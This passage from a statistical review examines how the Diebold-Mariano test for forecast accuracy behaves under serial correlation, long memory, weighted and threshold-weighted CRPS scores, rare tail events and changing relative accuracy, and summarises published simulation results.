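This advice is sound only if the one-step-ahead differentials are uncorrelated. They were not in one case from Coroneo and Iacone's comparison of the US Survey of Professional Forecasters with a no-change forecast. For the current quarter's unemployment rate from 2007 to 2016, the 40 squared-error differentials had autocorrelations of 0.67 and 0.30 at lags 1 and 2, mainly because the errors of the no-change forecast were persistent. With m = 0 the statistic was 2.83, which is significant at the 1% level. The Bartlett estimator with m = 5 gave 1.81 and the periodogram test gave 1.57, neither of which is significant even at the 10% level. Shin and Schor replicate this comparison with their R package.

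In an earlier version of the paper, *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples*, Coroneo and Iacone (2015) isolated the effect of the critical values. They simulated forecast errors that were correlated between the two methods and over one to five time steps. The table gives the size of tests at the 5% level under squared error.

| Test | n = 40, one step | n = 40, five steps | n = 120, one step | n = 120, five steps |
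|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangular, normal critical values | 7.7% | 19.6% | 5.9% | 8.6% |
| Bartlett, short lag, normal critical values | 8.5% | 9.7% | 6.8% | 7.5% |
| Bartlett, short lag, fixed-smoothing | 5.6% | 6.1% | 5.3% | 6.2% |
| Bartlett, longer lag, fixed-smoothing | 5.0% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| Periodogram, cube-root rule | 4.5% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 4.9% |

The short lag is m = 2 for n = 40 and m = 3 for n = 120. The longer lag is m = 5 for n = 40 and m = 9 for n = 120. The second and third rows use the same statistic with different critical values. Changing the critical value alone lowers the size at n = 40 from between 8% and 10% to about 6%.

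The 2020 paper also tested a block bootstrap, which resamples stretches of consecutive differentials to obtain critical values. It controlled size about as well as the fixed-smoothing tests and had comparable power. The test with m = 0 and normal critical values rejected about 13% of the time with 120 one-step-ahead forecasts when the errors had an autoregressive coefficient of 0.8.

### Strongly persistent differentials

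In these simulations the correlation mostly fades within a few steps. To see what happens when it fades slowly, Coroneo and Iacone generated the differentials directly in the 2021 version of their study of strong dependence. Each differential equals ρ times its predecessor plus independent normal noise, and its expected value is zero. The design has no loss function, so the results apply to any differentials that behave this way, including CRPS differentials. All the tests use fixed-smoothing critical values at the 5% level.

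| Test | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 50, B = 1 | 4.6% | 4.8% | 6.0% | 8.6% | 15.0% | 42.7% |
| n = 50, B = 3 | 4.9% | 6.1% | 13.1% | 25.4% | 41.9% | 72.7% |
| n = 50, B = 13 | 4.9% | 15.7% | 39.8% | 56.9% | 69.5% | 87.4% |
| n = 100, B = 4 | 5.1% | 5.7% | 9.5% | 18.2% | 33.0% | 67.3% |

With the recommended B, the test rejects at close to the nominal rate when the autocorrelation coefficient ρ is at most about 0.5, but far too often when ρ is 0.9. At that value, 50 differentials carry about as much information on the mean as three independent values. A swing that lasts longer than the sample moves the sample mean away from zero, but the periodogram captures only part of the swing because the sample does not contain a full cycle. Doubling the sample reduces the excess rejections only modestly.

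The published study, Coroneo and Iacone (2024), reaches similar results using forecasts instead of simulated differentials. One forecaster uses a persistent predictor but is off by a constant, and the other always issues the average outcome, with the constant chosen so that both have the same expected squared error. In samples of 50, the periodogram test with B = 3 rejects 19% of the time when the predictor's autoregressive coefficient is 0.9, and 32% when it is 0.95. These rates are lower than in the table because the differential behaves like a series whose autoregressive coefficient is the square of the predictor's, plus noise.

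They then made the first forecaster better by one unit of expected squared error. With no persistence, the test with B = 3 detected this in 73% of samples of 50. With a coefficient of 0.8, it rejected in only 5.7% of samples, compared with 9.8% when the two were equally accurate. A rejection in such a sample is therefore no evidence of a difference. Using B = 1 limits false rejections, but the test then detects the difference in only 36% of samples, even without persistence.

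Coroneo and Iacone do not offer a corrected test for this situation. They advise users to run a unit root test first and to distrust results from a large B or a short truncation lag. This advice is hard to follow in their own euro-area data. For one-quarter-ahead inflation forecasts, the simple model's mean squared error was 0.135, compared with 1.418 for the constant forecast of 2%. The periodogram test did not reject equal accuracy with B = 2 (a statistic of 2.14 against a critical value of 2.78), but it did with B = 3 (2.56 against 2.45). The unit root test failed to reject a unit root in the simple model's forecast errors at seven of the eight horizons, which they attribute to the test's low power in a sample of 44 quarters. A user who relied on the unit root test would often be warned when the differentials are only moderately persistent.

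Coroneo and Iacone also mention newer sequential tests that require no assumption about dependence. They consider these promising but note that the tests assume bounded loss differentials. This is less of an obstacle for the CRPS than for squared error, but a user would still need an upper limit on the area between the two forecast distributions.

### Long memory

Kruse and colleagues measure long memory with a parameter, written δ here, that is zero for ordinary short-memory series. When δ is between 0 and 0.5, the autocovariance at lag j falls roughly in proportion to j^(2δ−1). They prove that in this case the size of the usual test tends to 100% as the sample grows.

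For each of several values of δ, Kruse and colleagues simulated 5,000 series of 50 differentials with expected value zero and tested each series at the 5% level. At δ = 0.4, the test with normal critical values rejected in about 65% of the series, and the Bartlett version with fixed-smoothing critical values and a truncation lag of 80% of the sample rejected in about 40%. Both rejected too often even for small positive values of δ. Rejection rates were somewhat higher with 2,000 differentials per series, so collecting more data does not help.

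Kruse and colleagues consider two corrections, both of which estimate δ from the lowest frequencies of the periodogram. One rescales the mean by n^(1/2−δ) instead of √n, uses a variance estimate that allows for long memory, and compares the result with the normal distribution. The other keeps the usual statistic but takes a fixed-smoothing critical value that depends on the estimated δ. In samples of 250, both tests rejected somewhat too often when the differentials had pure long memory, and the excess grew with δ. Both rejected too rarely when the differentials also contained short-run correlation. The fixed-smoothing version controlled size better and the rescaled version had more power, so they suggest reporting both. With no long memory, the corrections lost little power at n = 250.

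Their own application has 3,883 forecasts of stock-market volatility over the next 22 trading days. Adding the VIX, an index of the volatility implied by option prices, made the forecasts significantly more accurate according to the usual tests, but in most comparisons the improvement was not significant under the corrected tests. These corrections cannot be expected to help much with 40 quarterly forecasts, which contain very little information about δ.

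The paper's theory, which assumes squared error and normal series, explains how the differentials inherit long memory from the outcomes. If the two forecasts have different biases, the differentials have at least as much memory as the outcomes. If both are unbiased, some or all of the memory disappears.

A similar distinction holds for the CRPS when each of two benchmarks always issues the same distribution. Suppose the outcomes are normal with mean 0.5 and long memory, and F and G are normal with means 0 and 1 and the same standard deviation. Their expected scores are equal by symmetry. The differential rises steadily with the outcome, so it has the same δ as the outcomes. If instead F and G both have mean 0.5 and differ only in spread, the differential depends only on the outcome's distance from the mean. By a standard result on functions of normal series, its memory parameter is then 2δ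 − 0.5, or zero if that is negative. Outcomes with δ = 0.4 therefore give differentials with a memory parameter of 0.4 in the first case and 0.3 in the second, and both are large enough to invalidate the usual test.

### Size results on CRPS differentials

Few simulations measure the size of the test on the CRPS. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) includes one, although size is not its main subject. It compares two forecasts, G and H, on samples of 100 outcomes from a standard normal distribution. Under unweighted scores, the two-sided test favoured H in about 2.5% of the samples, the rate expected in each direction from a correctly sized 5% test when the forecasts are equally accurate. The outcomes were independent, so the result does not show how the test behaves under serial correlation.

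Coroneo, Iacone and Profumo (2023) did include serial correlation in the simulations in *Survey density forecast comparison in small samples*. Their simulated forecasts give probabilities for three intervals, and the outcome always falls in the middle one. F puts a random probability A_t on the lowest interval and the rest on the middle one, while G puts a random probability B_t on the highest interval and the rest on the middle one. A_t and B_t are independent of each other and follow the same distribution, so the two forecasts are equally accurate on average. A_t and B_t are each a sum of Q + 1 independent uniform variables. Values of A_t up to Q steps apart share some of these variables, as do values of B_t, which makes both series serially correlated.

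The loss in this simulation is the quadratic probability score, the sum of the squared errors of the three interval probabilities. It equals 2A_t² for F and 2B_t² for G. Suppose we replace the intervals with three equally spaced values, such as 1, 2 and 3. The distribution function of F then differs from the step function by A_t between 1 and 2 and matches it elsewhere, so the CRPS of F is A_t². Likewise, the CRPS of G is B_t². The CRPS differential is therefore exactly half the simulated one. Halving the differential doesn't change the Diebold-Mariano statistic, so the simulated rejection rates also hold exactly for the CRPS in this design. The table gives these rates for one-sided tests at the 5% level with n = 40 and 10,000 runs.

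| Correlation up to lag | Bartlett, m = 5, normal | Bartlett, m = 5, fixed-smoothing | Periodogram, B = 3, normal | Periodogram, B = 3, fixed-smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 4.9% | 7.6% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 6.4% | 7.8% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 12.9% | 8.9% | 9.6% | 6.9% |
| 6 | 15.2% | 11.2% | 11.7% | 8.2% |

Coroneo and colleagues conclude that fixed-smoothing tests have the correct size. That is fair when the correlation lasts only a few steps, but at lag 6 the Bartlett version can reject more than twice as often as it should. With 80 cases, it rejects 8.4% of the time and the periodogram test 6.2%. The simulation design also favors the test in one respect, because the outcome never changes and the correlation ends abruptly after Q steps.

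The earlier example in which one forecaster knows A and the other knows B is a harder case, because the autocorrelations of the CRPS differentials fade slowly. The k − 1 rule gave a size of about 31% there. The expected periodogram values, which follow from the autocorrelations, give an approximate size for the periodogram test. With n = 40 and B = 3, the three values average only about half of the long-run variance, and the size is roughly 12%. The size falls to roughly 8% with n = 100 and B = 4, and to roughly 6% with n = 400 and B = 7.

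## Simulations: how well the test detects real differences under the CRPS

Power depends on how large the expected differential is compared with its noise. If the expected differential is μ and the long-run variance is ω², the test statistic is centred near √n μ/ω. A two-sided test at the 5% level therefore reaches 80% power at about

$$n\approx(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\omega^2}{\mu^2}=7.85\,\frac{\omega^2}{\mu^2}.$$

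Changing the score changes both μ and ω, so the same two forecasts can need very different numbers of cases under different scores.

The main alternative to the CRPS is the logarithmic score, LogS(F, y) = −log f(y), where f is the density of the forecast distribution. Both scores are strictly proper, but the logarithmic score depends only on the density at the outcome, while the CRPS also rewards probability placed near the outcome. The table compares the two scores when outcomes are independent and standard normal, F is the correct distribution, and G is one of three wrong ones.

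| Forecast G | Cases needed, CRPS | Cases needed, logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0.5, standard deviation 1 | 129 | 126 |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 2 | 22 | 22 |
| Student t, 5 degrees of freedom, variance 1 | about 1,100 | about 540 |

With the CRPS, the test needs about as many cases as with the logarithmic score to detect errors in the mean or the spread, but twice as many to detect an error in the shape of the tails. At an outcome of 4, the density of the t distribution is 14 times the normal density, which gives a large logarithmic differential. The CRPS uses the distribution functions instead, and these differ by only 0.002 at that point.

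### A normal forecast against a Student t forecast

Lerch and colleagues simulated the third comparison in the table, following a design by Diks and colleagues. They drew independent standard normal outcomes and compared the normal forecast with the t forecast using two-sided tests at the 5% level, with 10,000 repetitions. Besides the CRPS and the logarithmic score, they used weighted scores that concentrate on outcomes below a threshold r. They chose the sample size n so that the expected number of outcomes below r was five, which gives n of about 30 for r = −1, 220 for r = −2 and 800 for r = −2.5.

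The tests on weighted scores favoured the correct forecast more often as the threshold r moved further into the tail, but the sample size n was growing at the same time. Diks and colleagues' results were therefore weaker evidence than they had seemed that focusing on the tail increases power. When Lerch and colleagues ran the unweighted tests on the same samples, the logarithmic score was competitive throughout, and in one-sided tests with r far in the tail it had much higher power than any of the weighted scores.

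### The Neyman-Pearson argument

A classical result, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, explains why the logarithmic score does well here. Suppose the outcomes come from one of two known densities, f₀ or f₁, and the task is to decide which. Of all tests that wrongly reject f₀ at most 5% of the time, the most powerful one rejects when f₁ makes the data sufficiently more likely than f₀ does, that is, when

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\frac{f_1(y_t)}{f_0(y_t)}>c .$$

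The left side is the sum of the logarithmic score differentials. A one-sided Diebold-Mariano test on the logarithmic score uses the same sum but replaces c with 1.645 √n ω̂. No test based on another score can be more powerful than the likelihood ratio test for this problem, and the test based on the logarithmic score is the closest to it.

Replacing c changes the threshold substantially, however. With 500 cases in the normal-against-t example, the likelihood ratio test needs c to be about −5, because the expected sum under the normal distribution is about −12.5. The Diebold-Mariano test requires a sum of roughly +8, because its null hypothesis is that the two forecasts have equal expected scores, not that f₀ is true. Its power therefore necessarily falls short of the optimum. Lerch and colleagues also point to the estimated critical value, which gives the test the wrong size in small samples.

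The lemma also assumes that one of the two forecasts is exactly right, which is rarely so in practice, although Lerch and colleagues cite a result that small departures from this reduce power only slightly. It applies to one-sided tests, and they call it only a partial explanation for two-sided tests. The logarithmic score also needs a density, which an ensemble doesn't have. The R package scoringRules first estimates one from the sample (Allen, 2023, *Weighted scoringRules*), so part of the differential then reflects the estimation method.

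### When neither forecast is correct

In another experiment by Lerch and colleagues, neither forecast was correct and the sample size stayed at 100. The experiment used a standard normal distribution and a heavy-tailed one, which matches the normal below zero and follows a Student t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom above zero. The outcomes came from one of these distributions, while one forecaster issued the other and the competing forecaster issued an equal mixture of the two.

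The mixture is the better forecast by any proper score. Under the CRPS, the mixture's distribution function lies halfway between the true one and the wrong one at every threshold, so its squared gap from the true one is a quarter as large as the wrong one's.

| | Outcomes | Better forecast | Worse forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | Normal | Mixture | Heavy-tailed |
| Scenario B | Heavy-tailed | Mixture | Normal |

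In scenario B the test on the CRPS favoured the mixture more often than the test on the logarithmic score did, the reverse of the earlier experiments. The reason is probably that the logarithmic differential has infinite variance, because the logarithmic score of the normal forecast grows with the square of the outcome and a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom has an infinite fourth moment. Infinite variance violates Assumption DM, and a single large outcome can inflate the standard error along with the mean. The CRPS differential can't exceed a limit set by the distance between the two forecasts, so its variance is finite.

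These results suggest that the logarithmic score generally has more power when one forecast is close to the truth and the forecasts differ mainly in tail shape. They also suggest that the CRPS is generally safer when outcomes may have much heavier tails than a forecast allows for, or when forecasts come as samples.

Evidence from weather forecasting also favours the CRPS. Möller and Grupe (2023), in *Investigating properties of statistical tests for comparing predictive performance*, applied several tests and scores to two statistically corrected temperature forecasts at different stations and lead times. The tests mostly agreed, but the original Diebold-Mariano test with the CRPS gave the most consistent and reliable results, and it was also the most reliable in their simulations of size and power. Their conference abstract gives no rejection rates, so it is unclear how large the advantage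 is. The finding is also hard to extend to short economic series, where simulations have shown that the original test rejects far too often.

### Keeping only the extreme cases

Users often care most about extreme outcomes, such as heatwaves or recessions, and may want to run the test on those cases alone. The extremist forecaster in Lerch and colleagues' simulation has both the lower absolute error and the lower CRPS on the highest 5% of outcomes.

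In that simulation the outcomes are standard normal overall, and a third of their variance is predictable. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part, the extremist shifts the perfect forecast up by 2.5, and the unconditional forecaster always issues the standard normal distribution. The table gives mean scores over 10,000 cases. The threshold of 1.64 is the 95th percentile of the outcomes.

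| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, outcomes above 1.64 only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

On the extreme cases alone, the extremist has the best score, 0.79 against 0.96 for the perfect forecaster. A Diebold-Mariano test on those cases would favour the extremist, and more data would only strengthen that result.

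Scoring only the cases with outcomes above a threshold ranks forecasts in the same way as multiplying each score by a weight w(y) that is 1 above the threshold and 0 otherwise. Gneiting and Ranjan showed in 2011 that the weighted score is no longer proper. If the outcome has density g, the forecast with the best expected score has a density proportional to w(y)g(y). With a threshold of 1.64, a forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by always giving zero probability to values below 1.64.

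Lerch and colleagues found that the reversal depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When the forecaster can predict most of the variation, the perfect forecast scores better even on the extreme cases. The problem is worst for outcomes that are hard to predict, such as economic growth.

A user can safely select cases based on the forecasts, for example by keeping only the days on which either method gave at least a 20% chance of more than 30 degrees. The forecasts were available before the outcome, so the ideal forecast still has the lowest expected score on those days.

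### The threshold-weighted CRPS

Gneiting and Ranjan proposed putting the weight inside the integral instead:

$$\mathrm{twCRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}w(z)\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz ,$$

where w(z) is not negative. This is the threshold-weighted CRPS. The weight now depends on the threshold z and not on the outcome, so every case counts and the score stays proper. If w(z) = 1 everywhere, it is the ordinary CRPS. To emphasise high outcomes, a user can set w(z) to 1 from r upwards and 0 below, or let it rise smoothly, for example as a normal distribution function centred on r.

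Allen gives a second form that makes the score easier to compute and understand:

$$\mathrm{twCRPS}(F,y)=E|v(X)-v(y)|-\tfrac12E|v(X)-v(X')| ,$$

where X and X′ are independent draws from F and v is a function whose increments are the integrals of w. If all the weight is above r, v(z) is the larger of z and r. The score is then the ordinary CRPS after raising every value below r to r, in both the forecast and the outcome. With r = 30 degrees, a day of 12 degrees and a day of 25 degrees both count as 30. The forecast still gets a penalty on those days for any probability it placed above 30.

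In the table above, the threshold-weighted CRPS again ranks the extremist last, at 0.575 against 0.018 for the perfect forecaster. But it hardly separates the perfect forecaster from the unconditional one, whereas the ordinary CRPS gives them 0.46 and 0.57. A smooth weight centred on 1.64 separates them better than the sharp cut-off, with 0.053 against 0.062.

The score is in regular use. For example, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026), a study of record-breaking heat, uses it alongside the CRPS. The study applies Diebold-Mariano tests to score differences between machine-learned weather models and the IFS, the physics-based model of the European weather centre.

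### Weights far in the tail favour the lighter-tailed forecast

Even with a proper score, a test on 100 cases can favour the wrong forecast. In Lerch and colleagues' scenarios A and B, the tests on weighted scores used only thresholds above r, and r varied.

In scenario A, the test on the threshold-weighted CRPS correctly favoured the mixture more often as r rose. In scenario B, its correct rejections fell to zero as r rose, while wrong rejections in favour of the normal forecast became more common. The mixture has a lighter tail than its competitor in scenario A and a heavier one in scenario B, so in both scenarios the test favoured the forecast with the lighter tail more often as r rose.

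The cause is a shortage of outcomes above r. If the weight is 1 above r and 0 below, and the outcome is below r, the score is

$$\int_r^{\infty}\bigl(1-F(z)\bigr)^2dz .$$

It doesn't depend on the outcome, and it is smaller for the forecast that gives less probability to values above r. In scenario B with r = 4, the true probability of exceeding r is 0.8%, so a sample of 100 has no such outcome about 45% of the time. In those samples the normal forecast has the lower score in every case, by the same margin, although it gives far too little probability to large values.

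Lerch and colleagues therefore suspect that the good results in scenario A came from the lighter tail of the mixture rather than from better discrimination. Another weighted score in their study, the conditional likelihood score, evaluates the forecast only when the outcome is in the region of interest, so when none of the 100 outcomes exceeded r, both forecasts scored zero and the test had no power.

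They conclude that weighted scores do little to increase power. In their study of US growth and inflation forecasts, the p-values were generally larger under the threshold-weighted CRPS than under the ordinary one.

### The case for weighted scores

Besides power, the choice of score can depend on which outcomes matter most to the user. Gneiting and Ranjan wanted to emphasise part of the outcome range while keeping the score proper, and the threshold-weighted CRPS does this. Two imperfect forecasts can rank differently under the weighted and unweighted scores, and a flood agency may have good reason to prefer the ranking from a score weighted towards high water.

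de Punder, Diks and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, give a small example of how an unweighted score can mislead such a user. A vase holds one silver ball, two orange and three blue, and Jim wins a car if he draws the silver one. Jim believes the numbers are one, four and one, while his friend Pam believes they are two, one and three. Pam has the better expected logarithmic score because she is right about the blue balls. But Jim is exactly right about the chance of winning the car, which is all that he cares about.

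They also prove a version of the Neyman-Pearson lemma for this kind of user. When the two competing hypotheses specify the density only inside a region of interest, the most powerful test uses the censored likelihood ratio. This takes the density for outcomes inside the region, and for all other outcomes only the total probability of landing outside. The result is consistent with Lerch and colleagues. The unweighted logarithmic score has more power when both densities are fully specified, because differences outside the region are also evidence about which one is true, but detecting those differences doesn't help a user to whom they are irrelevant.

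De Punder and colleagues show that the CRPS of the censored forecast equals the threshold-weighted CRPS when the weight is 1 on one side of a threshold and 0 on the other. The two scores differ when the weight is on a central region. For example, if a central bank puts all the weight on inflation between 1% and 3%, the threshold-weighted CRPS still depends on how a forecast divides the remaining probability between values below 1% and values above 3%. The censored CRPS ignores this division.

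In applications to stock returns, US inflation and Dutch temperatures, De Punder and colleagues used Diebold-Mariano-type statistics to eliminate weak methods from a set of six. Censored scores left a strictly smaller set than conditional scores in 56% of the comparisons, and the sets from conditional scores were 1.82 times as large on average. These results show that censoring is usually better than conditioning once a user has decided to focus on a region, but not that focusing gives more power than the unweighted score. They concede that their lemma gives no guidance when both forecasts are wrong, since a most powerful test then generally doesn't exist.

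Allen argues that weighted scores may be less powerful, but that a significant difference is easier to interpret because the user knows which outcomes it concerns. This seems the best reason to use them, since weighting does not reliably raise the chance of a significant result. A user who needs to know which method forecasts heat better should weight the score towards heat and accept that the test will need more data.

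### Scarce tail events

How much more data is needed is the subject of an October 2026 paper by Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*. Its main loss is the interval score, not the CRPS. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the score is

$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha=(u-l)+\frac2\alpha(l-y)_++\frac2\alpha(y-u)_+ ,$$

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. The score is the width of the interval, plus a penalty when the outcome falls outside.

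When the outcome falls inside both intervals, the differential is just the difference in widths, which is known before the outcome occurs. For example, the interval from −2 to 2 scores 1 lower, which is better, than the interval from −2.5 to 2.5 whenever it contains the outcome. If the outcome is 3 and α = 0.01, the narrower interval scores 204 and the wider one 105, so the narrower one does worse by 99. In a sample without such a miss, the narrower interval scores better in every case, but the sample contains no evidence about whether that interval is too narrow.

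Coelho proves this for independent cases in which one interval lies inside the other. Let p be the probability that the outcome misses the narrower interval. A sample of n cases then contains no miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and when it contains none, the Diebold-Mariano test declares the narrower interval significantly better, whichever is really better. The result is exact when the widths are constant, if a zero variance estimate counts as a rejection, and holds in large samples when the widths vary.

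Now consider any test that declares the narrower interval better at most a share δ of the time when it isn't better. If p is at least α, the probability that this test declares it better can't exceed

$$\delta+1-(1-p)^n ,$$

even when it really is better. The proof moves the outcomes that miss the narrower interval to points beyond both intervals, which makes the narrower interval no better than the wider one. The change is invisible in a sample without misses, so a valid test must treat such a sample the same way in both situations.

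With n = 100, α = p = 0.001 and δ = 2.5%, a valid test can favour the narrower interval at most 12% of the time, but the Diebold-Mariano test favours it at least 90% of the time. The extra rejections occur just as often when the narrower interval is no better, so they don't reflect greater power.

The test can still wrongly favour the narrower interval when a few outcomes fall outside the intervals. In Coelho's simulations, the two intervals had the same expected score, so a two-sided 5% test should favour the narrower one 2.5% of the time. For 99% intervals and 250 cases, it did so 12.0% of the time with normal outcomes and 18.6% with heavy-tailed outcomes whose volatility changed. For 98% intervals, the rates were 7.3% and 13.5%. The test never favoured the wider interval more than 2.8% of the time. It favoured the narrower interval more than 5% of the time in every setting with fewer than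 25 expected misses, and in some heavy-tailed settings with up to 63.

The Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold correction and a fixed-smoothing test changed these rates by at most 1.5 percentage points. Both address errors in the variance estimate, but the problem here is skewness, because one interval scores slightly better in many cases and much worse in a few. A bootstrap that recalculates the test statistic on resampled cases and takes its critical values from the results captures this skewness. With the bootstrap, the rate was at most 3.6% except in the smallest setting, with about four expected misses, where it was 6.4%.

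The ordinary test worked well when there were many misses. At the sample size where a test with known variance would have 80% power, it had 74% to 84% power and never favoured the wrong interval. The number of misses needed is roughly the same at every coverage, so the number of cases needed grows in proportion to 1/α. Coelho also proposes a confidence interval that stays valid at any sample size without assumptions about the outcomes. This method needed a median of 126 to 237 misses to tell a wrong interval from the correct one at nominal coverages from 80% to 99.5%.

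The same bias appears in finance. Coelho compared risk forecasts for seven stock indices in windows of 250 days, using a score for forecasts of the size of large losses. Of the significant results that favoured the less cautious model, 18.4% contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9% of those that favoured the more cautious model. Bauer's earlier simulation study, *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025), had found that tests on forecasts of this kind have low power and can reject in the wrong direction.

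Much of the argument applies to a threshold-weighted CRPS with all its weight above r. Whenever the outcome is below r, the differential is known in advance and favours the forecast with the lighter tail. The theorem's proof also holds if both forecast distributions stay the same from case to case. Moving the outcomes above r much further out makes the lighter-tailed forecast the worse one, provided that outcomes exceed r at least as often as the two forecasts predict on average. The upper limit on the power of a valid test is then the same, with p as the probability of exceeding r.

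Suppose that every day F gives a 1% chance of more than 35 degrees and G gives 3%, and both spread this probability evenly between 35 and 37. F scores better by 0.0005 on each day below 35 degrees and worse by 0.039 on a day that reaches 37. If 2% of days reach 37 and the rest stay below 35, G is better on average. But 36% of samples of 50 days contain no day that reaches 37, and in those samples F scores better every day.

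Coelho's rejection rates and the figure of 25 misses are specific to the interval score, and a threshold-weighted CRPS may need more or fewer. The argument does not apply to the ordinary CRPS, because its differential varies with the outcome wherever the two distribution functions differ. It applies partly to a smooth weight function, because outcomes below r still have some influence.

Coelho recommends reporting the number of cases in which the differential departed from its predictable value. For the threshold-weighted CRPS, this is the number of outcomes above the threshold r, which is about four for 400 daily forecasts with r at the 99th percentile.

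## Theory and simulations: when relative accuracy changes over time

The power calculations above treat the expected differential as the same in every case, as Assumption DM requires, but relative accuracy often changes over time. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, compares US output growth forecasts from the Federal Reserve and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Both were roughly on target from 2003 to 2007. The survey forecasts then underestimated the severity of the 2007–09 recession more than the Federal Reserve's did, and afterwards the Federal Reserve's forecasts overestimated the recovery more.

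The ranking can reverse even if neither method changes. For the earlier normal forecasts with mean 0 and standard deviations 1 (F) and 2 (G), the expected CRPS differential changes from −0.092 to +0.092 if the standard deviation of the outcomes rises from 1 to 2. Rossi makes the related point that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change.

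Someone comparing two forecasting methods may want to know which was better on average over the sample, which is better now, or whether the ranking changed. These questions can have different answers, and the Diebold-Mariano test addresses only the first.

### Which method was better on average

Suppose there are 400 differentials with independent noise of variance 1. Their mean is +0.5 in the first half of the sample and −0.5 in the second, so G is better at first and F later, but the two are equally accurate on average. The mean differential over the whole sample therefore differs from zero only through noise, and its true standard error is 1/√400 = 0.05.

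The estimated standard error is much larger. The variance estimators measure each differential from the overall mean, which is about zero, so neighbouring deviations tend to have the same sign. The shift adds about 0.25 to the sample variance and to every sample autocovariance at a short lag. With Bartlett weights, these add up to 0.25(m + 1), so the variance estimate is about 3 at m = 7 instead of the correct 1. The table shows the effect on a 5% test, ignoring noise in the variance estimate.

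| Truncation lag m | Estimated long-run variance | Rejections of the true null | Mean differential needed to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct variance | 1.0 | 5% | 0.098 |
| 0 | 1.25 | 2.8% | 0.110 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.6% | 0.139 |
| 7 | 3.0 | 0.07% | 0.170 |
| 19 | 5.8 | almost none | 0.236 |

A test that almost never rejects a true null hypothesis also misses real differences. If the means are +0.64 and −0.36 instead, G is better by 0.14 on average. A test with the correct variance would detect this 80% of the time, and the Bartlett test with m = 7 about 28% of the time. A user who checks the autocorrelations would also see values of about 0.2 at every short lag. These look like a reason to choose a longer m, which would make the problem worse.

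Harvey and colleagues prove the general result in their 2024 paper on unstable environments. Let V be the variance over time of the expected differential (0.25 in the example). The usual estimate exceeds the true long-run variance by V times a factor that grows with the truncation lag m. Since m has to grow with the sample size n for the normal limit to hold, the estimate grows without bound. The statistic then shrinks towards zero when the methods are equally accurate on average, so the size of the test tends to zero.

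If one method is better on average, √n times the mean differential grows faster than the estimated standard deviation, so the test still rejects once n is large enough. But the smallest difference it can detect shrinks in proportion to √(m/n) instead of 1/√n. If m grows like the cube root of n, halving this difference takes eight times as many cases, rather than four times as many.

In a short sample, the test may fail to detect a difference in average accuracy, however large it is. Suppose F is better by an amount g in the first quarter of 75 cases and worse by g in the rest, so that G is better by g/2 on average. A larger g raises both the mean differential and its estimated standard error, so with the Bartlett estimator and m = 7 the statistic levels off at about 1.9, just below the critical value of 1.96. Harvey and colleagues simulated a similar design with a smooth change. With 75 cases,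 the power of the ordinary test barely rose above 5%, and it did not increase steadily with the size of the difference.

### A variance estimate that follows the changing mean

Harvey and colleagues keep the mean differential in the numerator and change only the variance estimate. In place of the overall mean, they subtract a local mean from each differential,

$$\hat\mu_t=\sum_{s=1}^{n}w_{t,s}\,d_s ,$$

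where the weights w_{t,s} sum to one and fall off in a bell shape as s moves away from t. The autocovariances then come from the deviations d_t − μ̂_t. With their recommended setting and 150 cases, the bell has a standard deviation of about five cases. In the example above, the local mean is close to +0.5 or −0.5 except near the break, so subtracting it removes most of the shift.

Harvey and colleagues prove that the modified statistic has a standard normal limit under equal average accuracy, whether or not the expected differential changes over time. The expected differential must be a fixed function of time that is smooth apart from a limited number of jumps, and the variance of the differentials may also change. These assumptions concern only the differentials, so the result applies to CRPS differences. The local averages also absorb some of the noise, which matters in small samples, and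 Harvey and colleagues take their critical values from simulated independent normal series of the same length.

The table gives rejection rates at the 5% level from 50,000 simulated series. In the columns with a shift, the expected differential moves smoothly from −0.5 to +0.5 around the middle of the sample, so the methods are equally accurate on average.

| Noise | n | Ordinary, no shift | Ordinary, shift | Modified, no shift | Modified, shift |
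|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 75 | 5.0% | 0.2% | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| Independent | 150 | 5.0% | 0.1% | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| Independent | 300 | 5.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Autoregressive, coefficient 0.5 | 75 | 6.5% | 2.9% | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| Autoregressive, coefficient 0.5 | 150 | 5.9% | 1.9% | 7.1% | 7.0% |
| Autoregressive, coefficient 0.5 | 300 | 5.6% | 1.3% | 6.3% | 6.3% |

When the standard deviation of the noise also changed by a factor of three or six, the modified test rejected the null hypothesis between 5.1% and 7.9% of the time in samples of 150 cases. When the expected differential was constant, it had almost the same power as the ordinary test.

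The modified test rejects somewhat too often when the noise is positively correlated, because an average over a few neighbouring cases follows persistent noise as well as real changes in accuracy. The simulations include only mild correlation, but with the strongly persistent differentials discussed earlier, the modified estimate would probably be much too small.

Whether the standard error should account for slow swings in relative accuracy depends on what the user wants to conclude. Suppose F is better in recessions and G in expansions, and a sample contains mostly expansions. The modified test may correctly find that G was better over those years. But the mix of recessions and expansions was partly luck, and someone choosing a forecasting method for the next twenty years needs a standard error that allows for that luck. Harvey and colleagues point out that their null hypothesis concerns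 only the sample period, and that another period could give a different answer.

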